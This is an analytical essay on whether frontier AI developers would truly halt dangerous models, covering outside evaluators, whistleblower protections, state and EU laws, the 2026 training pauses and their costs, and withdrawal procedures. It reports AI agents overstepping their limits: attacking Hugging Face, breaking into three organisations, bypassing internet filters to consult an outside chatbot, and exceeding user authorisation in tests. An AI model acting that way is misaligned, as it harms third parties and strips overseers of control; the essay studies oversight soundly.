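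The incentive is stronger for reviewers in lower tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in Anthropic's lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. That prospect may not influence SecureBio at all, but readers of its findings will have to wonder whether it did.

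METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, gained better access in October, and criticised the company again in November. A developer with something to hide would have been unwise to invite such a reviewer back, so by Spence's test the invitation is stronger evidence that Anthropic has nothing to hide than hiring an unknown firm would be. But this still depends on Anthropic continuing to choose good evaluators. A government could remove that dependence by assigning evaluators to developers or paying for them from a levy on the industry.

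Governments could also avoid the problem of trade secrets by reading the full reports themselves. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted findings. That would not help ordinary readers much, but it would give the evidence to lawmakers, who do not sell a competing model.

### Employees as witnesses

An employee can report things that no inspector thought to ask about. A researcher who hears a manager say that the launch will go ahead regardless of the test results has learned more about the company's willingness to halt than METR could learn from a month of log files. But the researcher can lose their job for speaking up.

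California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of these people. A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. But the law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the matter. An employee who told a journalist, or an embedded evaluator from a nonprofit, could not rely on this section of the law.

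That gap matters because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks the dismissals could discourage others from being frank with outsiders, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

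All three researchers criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He wrote that he had asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

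Others can check most of what these former staff said against the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published. This matters because people who have just lost their jobs may hold a grudge, and former staff can be wrong about plans they no longer see.

Staff do not always favor caution, either. In 2023 most of OpenAI's workforce threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and employees of a company that has just gone public may own shares that would lose value in a long halt. Employees are useful as witnesses because a few will talk when something is badly wrong, and one is enough.

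### What the laws can stop

A law can bind a developer more firmly than its own policy can, because the developer cannot repeal the law. Existing laws differ in whether they penalise a broken promise and whether they let an authority stop a model.

| Measure | Main duties | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; no power to block a release |
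| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations; no power to block a release |
| EU AI Act (enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026) | Assess and reduce systemic risks; give the European Commission information and access | The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
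| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None; the accord is voluntary |

SB 53 comes closest to enforcing a developer's own promise. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek a penalty against a developer that does not follow its framework. If the framework contained a firm commitment to halt, breaking that commitment would be illegal.

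The developer still writes the framework and can amend it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because specific commitments are easier to violate.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic already makes one submission for the law and a different one "for real", because it drew up a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He is right that there are two documents. Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December 2025 and said it would keep the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which might go beyond the law or differ from it.

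His description is harsher than the facts require, since a company may have good reasons to promise more in public than it is willing to defend in court. But the separation matters because the penalty in SB 53 applies to the compliance framework. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, it was rewriting the other document, which the attorney general was not enforcing. The compliance framework is therefore the first place for outsiders to check which of Anthropic's promises have legal force.

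The fines are also small. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The European maximum of 3 percent would cost it about eleven days of sales, which is enough to influence a decision but perhaps not to outweigh months of delay.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version the governor agreed to sign closely follows California's law and omits that prohibition.

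The European Commission can take a model off the market and can demand access to evaluate one. Of everything in the four measures, these powers come closest to an enforceable halt. But the AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would struggle to use these powers against a training run or a model that a developer kept for itself.

The White House Accord has the right signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), but a company could ignore it without breaking any law. It may even have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge, and Mowshowitz took that omission as a sign that the company was backing away from what Altman had promised.

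Inspection and law do more together than either does alone. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a company launched despite a penalty of 4 because it expected only a 50 percent chance of enforcement. If an inspector inside the building raised that chance to 90 percent, the company would halt, because its expected loss from launching would be 12.6, compared with 12 from halting. SB 53 sets penalties but doesn't put an inspector inside the company, and no penalty is attached to METR's inspection role at Anthropic.

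Amodei proposes combining outside inspection with law. He argues that federal legislation should have at least five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The first three would require every developer to do things Anthropic already does. The last two would go beyond any American law now in force, because an authority would need the power to delay a training run or a release to enforce them.

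He also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that complied could still be sued, and a developer that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the harm it caused. Amodei does not think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory risk assessments would have much effect. He can't see how to write reporting requirements that a determined company couldn't game, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. An official who received one would have to interpret the same ambiguous test results that developers face now, and would probably know less about the model.

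A law with real power to block a model would also leave outsiders guessing whether the regulator, rather than the developer, was willing to stop it. Officials have a considerable advantage over developers because they do not lose revenue when a model is withheld. But they answer to politicians, and the Trump administration has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

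## What the halts and restricted releases of 2025 and 2026 cost

Developers have already halted or restricted several models, so outsiders can examine their actions as well as their promises. People who trust the promises think these decisions involved real sacrifices, while sceptics think the delays did the companies little harm or could hardly have been avoided.

The best-known sacrifice, Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first Claude, came before any frontier safety framework existed. Amodei held the model back partly to avoid setting off a race, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. That estimate assumes a company of about 50 people could have won a large share of ChatGPT's customers, which nobody can know.

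A smaller case from February 2025 is easier to judge. Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg. Rivals were preparing launches of their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests, which delayed the launch by a few days. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. When Claude Opus 4 came out three months later, the safeguards were ready and didn't delay the launch.

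### Eight cases from 2026

Developers halted or restricted models far more often in 2026, and usually for longer.

| Case | Length | Trigger | Did a published threshold require it? | Who could check it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to partners (April) | February to June, by Amodei's count | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Apparently not | Partners, and customers without access | Partners' use of the model |
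| Anthropic pauses outside cyber evaluations and riskier training (July and August) | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Apparently not | Only Anthropic | Other training |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face | Unclear | Only OpenAI | Preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra (September) | Open-ended | Its "Critical" rating for cyberattacks | Yes | Any user can test what the model refuses | Sale of the model's other abilities |
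| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | Until it had more safeguards | An agent's escape from network restrictions | Apparently not | Only OpenAI | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Past its planned October release | The model exceeded its authority in internal tests | Unclear | Anyone could see the missing launch, but not the tests | Work on later models |
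| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (announced in November) | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters it did not consider good enough | Apparently not | Anyone could see that launches had stopped, but not why | Sale of models already released |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (announced in November) | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Apparently not | METR's embedded staff, in principle | Smaller-scale research |

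A published threshold clearly applied in only one of the eight cases, GPT-6 Astra. In the others, the developer seems to have acted on its own judgement or because something had gone wrong. The developers deserve some credit for stopping when their policies probably did not require it, but the policies were a poor guide to their decisions, since anyone relying on them would have failed to predict most of the halts.

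Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Outsiders can't check how long that lead was. The restriction partly failed, because an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

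### Halts that followed an accident

A halt that follows an accident is weaker evidence that a developer is willing to stop, because a developer with no scruples would probably have stopped too. It would have had to answer to the victims, and it could not have been sure that another accident wouldn't happen soon.

The halts of July and August 2026 were of this kind. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded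 for succeeding at tasks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns.

But a company can stop more work than an accident requires. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the filters on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, as almost any company would have. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government sites in the summer.

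That wider pause is the part that could count as a sacrifice, though OpenAI did not quantify the competitive harm it complained of. An outside commenter on LessWrong guessed that the company's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about six weeks.

After a test result, OpenAI kept one of GPT-6 Astra's abilities off general sale but went ahead with the rest of the launch. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt in development until a model at this level has adequate safeguards, so by going ahead OpenAI in effect claimed that it had them. The version on general sale refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full abilities.

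OpenAI gave up the whole release of GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving it shortly before its planned launch in October because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, one of several researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, explained that asking a system to achieve a goal does not give it permission to do anything that might help. He thought it "great news" that a company would stop a release over a failed safety test, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

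This is probably OpenAI's best evidence of willingness, since it put a disappointing test result ahead of a planned launch. But commercial caution could also explain the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to sell it. Few businesses would want an agent that takes actions they haven't approved, and after the Hugging Face attack another escape would have been very damaging. OpenAI also replaced the model fairly quickly. By early December it had classified a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for self-improvement, according to Diario TI.

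The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 raises a similar question about motive. Anthropic gave up sales by choice if it ordered the suspension itself, but merely complied if an authority ordered it. Without firm evidence of who gave the order, the case supports neither side.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Anthropic's training delay is a better test because, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data.

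*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Anthropic wanted the pause mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft. If it is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

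The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some launches slipped as a result. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reported that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Because Anthropic's staff use Claude to write most of their code, that delay could slow all the company's other work.

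Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though it may still use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Diario TI reports that the company has also built tightly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own.

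Of these steps, the transfers may turn out to be the biggest sacrifice. A six-week delay ends in January, but people who move indefinitely can't do capability research while they are away. In CSET's terms this is an installment cost, and employees or embedded evaluators could check in a year whether Anthropic was still keeping those people off capability research.

In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI reports that he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end any of them without breaking its word.

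Anthropic's policy probably did not require the delay. Constantin notes that a few weeks earlier the company had said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which is roughly where the policy's remaining promises to delay begin. But those promises don't cover a close race against rivals that may be careless, and Amodei describes a close race. If he is right, Anthropic delayed in the situation for which it had withdrawn its promise in February. That reflects well on the company's character, but it does not show that its written policy is a good guide to what it will do.

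A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They announced no new halt. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They also proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

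OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive. Publishing them was a small sunk cost signal, because OpenAI can't take them back. OpenAI gave up very little in the rest of the essay. Tech Trenches points out that the essay contains no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body.

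### What the share price can and cannot show

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, and WPXI reported that they closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. For several reasons, the rise is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little.

Investors already knew about the delay. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, and listed this among the risks to its business. Anyone who bought shares at the flotation on 19 November could have taken the delay into account, so the share price probably reflected much of its cost before Amodei's essay appeared. The essay first disclosed the pause in releases, the staff transfers and the 14-day wait.

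Index funds may also have pushed up the price. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay. The stock was already volatile. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 and that its value had reached $2 trillion on the first day, then settled to about $1.3 trillion. The shares had briefly traded below $83 the week before the essay.

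Over the preceding weekend, rumours had also spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. If they were true, the delay might have been a response to something alarming, and some investors might have bought shares because the company seemed further ahead than they had realised. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and Nolan reports that some experts thought them exaggerated or mistaken. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said that the finding did not affect RSA, a widely used encryption method.

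The rumours are a poor explanation for the delay, because Anthropic had disclosed its decision in the prospectus a month before they spread. Anthropic could have known of a breakthrough before everyone else, but no public evidence suggests that it did.

The flotation affects how much the delay can prove. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion, so it could afford to wait much more easily than a start-up that needs its next product to survive. It also now has shareholders who can object, but they had little reason to do so on a day when the shares rose by a sixth. We therefore don't yet know whether Anthropic would delay a model against their wishes.

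### How to estimate what a delay costs

The estimated cost of a delay is the extra sales the model would have brought in during that time, plus the value of customers who go to a rival in the meantime and don't come back. The value of the work the company does anyway, and of any reputation it gains by waiting, reduces that total.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer with sales of $1 billion a week delays a model by six weeks. In the cheap case, the model would have raised sales by 20 percent, so the delay costs $1.2 billion in sales. Other research makes up for half the lost time, few customers leave, and the delay improves the company's reputation, which attracts recruits and cautious buyers. In the expensive case, the model would have raised sales by 50 percent, other research makes up for only one week, many customers leave, and the company's reputation doesn't improve.

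| Billions of dollars (invented) | Cheap case | Expensive case |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth forgone | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Lead lost to rivals | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Work recovered | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Reputation gained | −1.0 | 0 |
| Net cost | 0 | 5.5 |

The same six weeks could therefore cost nothing or about a tenth of a year's sales. The largest part of the difference comes from customers lost to rivals, and outsiders can't measure that loss until long afterwards. Any loss would also come late, because even if pretraining had started in November instead of January, the model would not have been on sale that November. Anthropic's sales for 2026 therefore won't show what the delay cost.

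A developer with no intention of halting a dangerous model would gladly have delayed a release for the publicity if the delay cost almost nothing, but would probably have found a cheaper way to look responsible if it cost several billion dollars.

To pass Spence's test, the delay must also be worse for an unwilling developer than for a willing one. Both would lose about the same amount in sales, but a developer that cares about safety would value six weeks of alignment work much more than an indifferent one would. The security work distinguishes them less, since both want to protect their weights. Outsiders could therefore learn more from how Anthropic spent the six weeks than from the length of the delay.

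At the same invented rates, holding back a finished model for 17 weeks, roughly from February to June, would cost between $3.4 billion and $8.5 billion in sales growth before any offsets. The net cost was presumably lower, because Anthropic's partners were using Mythos for some of that time and the publicity was enormous. Even so, it is plausible that the Mythos restriction cost more than the November delay, although Anthropic said much less about its cost at the time.

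### The argument that it was marketing

The software developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches makes the fullest argument that Anthropic's delay was a publicity exercise. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough, and it also decides what counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. The developer sees no sign that anyone will check which jobs used the new model.

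Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the flotation. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile round-up of reactions, quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as telling CNBC that "we called for pacing, not pausing". That is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it implies that customers could keep buying improved models while the company held back others.

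A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway, in which case the pause would be a normal part of its schedule. The dates fit METR's finding that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If the company had several new models to refine, its computers and staff had plenty to do. The delay could still have been real, but Anthropic would have lost less than if they had sat idle for six weeks.

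The prospectus is the best evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay, because a company can face serious legal trouble for making a false statement in one. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did move something. More than 100 people are changing jobs inside the company, so many employees would know if the story were false. Another commenter thought someone would report it if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

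The timing doesn't fit the marketing argument very well either. Anthropic described the delay as a risk before its flotation and as a safety measure afterwards. A company trying to raise its share price would have preferred to present it as a safety measure first, although American securities rules restrict what a company can say in public around a flotation. Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to launches and fundraising, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic had so many launches and filings in 2026 that almost any announcement would have been close to one.

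Anthropic's lobbying is harder to explain away. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model under the bill, and only by showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for regulators who could block training runs and releases that posed an unacceptable risk, and for states to be free to go further.

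Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever Amodei writes in his essays, according to Diario TI. Anthropic may have changed its mind between October and November, and outsiders can check by watching which bill its lobbyists support in the new Congress. Unlike a voluntary delay, a law would bind the company, so its lobbying is probably better evidence than a delay of what restrictions it would accept.

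Some critics think Anthropic would profit from the law it wants. A company that has just raised $81.3 billion could afford testing, embedded evaluators and a long waiting period, but they would be a serious burden for a smaller company trying to catch up. A company could sincerely want such rules and also benefit from them. But any commercial benefit, like any gain in reputation, has to be counted against the cost of the delay, which makes the delay a less convincing sacrifice.

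### Why many safety researchers were unimpressed

Safety researchers mostly accepted that Anthropic had delayed its model and argued about whether the delay was long enough to matter. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But his group thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. The group wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, which Amodei calls "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

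In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, criticized the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. After reading the new essay, he thought the proposal was closer to 85.

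Häggström is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human help. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once this begins. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would add 12 to 18 months. Anthropic's wait therefore seems too short by the standard Amodei proposes. Anthropic could reply that a company that waited 90 days on its own would fall behind rivals that didn't wait.

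Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would recognise that it couldn't build AI safely, or would then stop. The November delay doesn't explain this either, because Anthropic delayed out of a wish to do better, while still believing it could build the next model safely. It has not yet faced evidence that it shouldn't build the next model at all.

Some critics had made up their minds before the announcement. Shortly before the flotation, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, said in a public statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Nolan also reported that several prominent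 safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months.

The coalition published its statement before Amodei's essay, so it was not responding to the steps he announced there. But the statement is relevant to why Anthropic publicised the delay when it did. A company that has used its reputation for caution to recruit staff has more to gain from a visible sacrifice when former allies are publicly calling it unsafe. As in the earlier example with two developers, a larger gain makes an unwilling company more likely to make the same sacrifice. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, some weeks before the statement, so the criticism is a better explanation for the essay than for the delay.

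## Whether preparation makes stopping easier or launching easier

During its training delay, Anthropic is tightening security, improving its training data, and checking whether people can still monitor models built with new algorithms, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This work should make the next model safer, but most of it prepares Anthropic to train and launch that model. Little of it would help the company withdraw the model later.

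People who disagree about whether preparation shows willingness to halt often have different preparations in mind. Filters, monitoring and weight security let a developer release a capable model at lower risk. To stop a model, a developer needs someone with the authority to order a halt, a tested way to cut off access, an older model to fall back on, contracts that let it withdraw the model, and a plan for staff who use the model in their own work.

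METR's *Common Elements* (2025), which describes what frontier safety frameworks share, lists the conditions for halting a deployment separately from the protections for a model and its weights. The conditions establish when a company should stop, but its staff also need to know whom to call and what to switch off. Developers have published much less about these procedures than about their filters.

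### How filters change the decision

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the company expected to lose 9 by going ahead. Keeping an older model ready reduced what it would lose by halting from 12 to 7, so it halted. Filters instead reduce the expected loss from going ahead. If they cut that loss from 9 to 5, the company has even less reason to halt, which is fine as long as the filters work.

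But filters can fail after a launch, for example if someone finds a reliable way around them. The expected loss then goes back to 9.

| Preparation | Before launch | If the filters fail after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Filters only | Launches (5 against 12) | Leaves the model running (9 against 12) |
| Fallback model only | Halts (9 against 7) | Has nothing to withdraw |
| Filters and fallback model | Launches (5 against 7) | Withdraws the model (9 against 7) |

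A company with both filters and a fallback can launch a model safely and still withdraw it later. But customers come to depend on a launched model, which makes withdrawing it more expensive. If that raised the cost of halting from 7 to 10, the company would leave the model running even though it had a fallback. Filters can therefore make a later halt harder by permitting the launch that creates this dependence.

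Much of this engineering aims to keep a model in service, as Anthropic's plans from October 2024 show. According to the company's log of policy updates, if someone found a way past the safeguards, staff would patch them, or adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its limits if an immediate patch wasn't possible. Under Anthropic's policy, if several temporary safeguards were adequate, the company was to choose the one that changed customers' experience least. These are sensible ways to handle a small problem, but a company that always repairs its models while they run gets no practice at withdrawing one.

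Some preparations make both launching and stopping easier. Weight security lets a company launch a model under its own rules and preserves its ability to stop, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Monitoring can catch misuse by customers and provide the evidence for withdrawing a model.

### The steps of a withdrawal

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues set out a four-stage procedure adapted from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. The stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery.

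During preparation, the company works out how its model could cause serious harm, decides what would trigger a response, who could order it and what tools they would use, and tells customers what to expect. Once the model is in use, staff check usage data and outside reports for those triggers and decide whether a warning is real.

To respond, the company chooses a restriction that fits the danger, from blocking a few accounts to shutting the model down. It needs several options because managers will hesitate to cut off every customer, especially when the evidence is still uncertain. During recovery, the company investigates the cause, repairs or replaces the model, and decides whether it is safe to release again.

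The paper covers models that customers already use, but a company needs a similar procedure for training. Stopping a training run is technically easy, since developers regularly save their progress and can resume from the last saved copy. The cost comes from leaving expensive computers idle or finding them other work. A plan for pausing training therefore needs to list other useful work for those computers.

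It also matters how many groups can each block a launch. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the first version of that framework, Mowshowitz suggested that risky launches should need approval from four separate groups, each with a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency until people had time to think. He contrasted this with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but could not veto.

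### What developers promised to rehearse

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to write incident procedures for pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold, responding to a security breach involving model weights, and dealing with severe weaknesses in a released model, if necessary by restricting access. It also promised to "run exercises to ensure our readiness". In its summary of the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised incident procedures.

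Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no such clause. It keeps some of the other arrangements that would help with a halt and drops several others.

| What a halt needs | October 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| A way to cut access | Procedures for restricting access in an emergency | Not mentioned |
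| A fallback | Replace a withdrawn model with a less capable one | Not mentioned |
| Suitable contracts | The officer checks major contracts against the policy | The same |
| Prepared staff | Tell staff that training pauses may happen | Not mentioned |
| Rehearsal | Exercises for the three kinds of incident | Not mentioned |

The list of changes in Anthropic's policy describes the February 2026 version as a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention the removal of the exercises. Anthropic may still hold them. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), the company has an emergency alert system for staff, and its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers how it responds to safety incidents. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has complained that the framework contains nothing binding about internal deployment (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If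 Calvin is right, the framework would not oblige Anthropic to practise taking a model away from its own staff.

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made its Preparedness team responsible for safety drills and gave an advisory group the job of maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the drills would "stress-test against the pressures of our business and our own culture". Such drills would give some evidence of whether people at OpenAI were willing to respond to an emergency when it was inconvenient, as well as whether they were able to.

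OpenAI replaced that document with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and it is unclear whether the drills continued. OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises. Staff assess how severe a suspected incident is, response teams contain it and look for the cause, and the company may review the lessons afterwards "if needed". The summary doesn't mention rehearsing any of this. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said that it had technical controls for rapid mitigation and was still improving its procedures.

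Neither company appears to have published the result of a drill. They might have held drills and kept the results private, since a detailed account of a failed shutdown could help an attacker, but outsiders can't give a company credit for drills they don't know about.

Anthropic (2026) reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its automated system for attacking its weapons filters needed only 24 to 48 hours to match or beat human attackers who had weeks or months. Anthropic has apparently not published a comparable figure for how quickly it could take a model out of service. None of the goals in the October roadmap involves rehearsing a halt.

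### The Hugging Face intrusion as an unplanned test

When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI faced the kind of emergency that a drill would simulate. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, except the date of OpenAI's announcement, which comes from KTVU.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Days since the intrusion began |
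|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The agents attacked Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | 5 |
| 20 | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI announced this publicly | 10 |

OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion with its own agents. The victim had gone public four days earlier, and the attack had been over for a week. Even the best shutdown procedure would not have helped before then, because OpenAI didn't know it had anything to shut down.

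METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This happened during a test of hacking ability, when staff had more reason than usual to watch the agents.

OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, and it paused some training afterwards. The dates therefore suggest that OpenAI had more trouble noticing the agents than stopping them. They don't show how long containment would have taken if OpenAI had noticed them on the first day, when hundreds were active.

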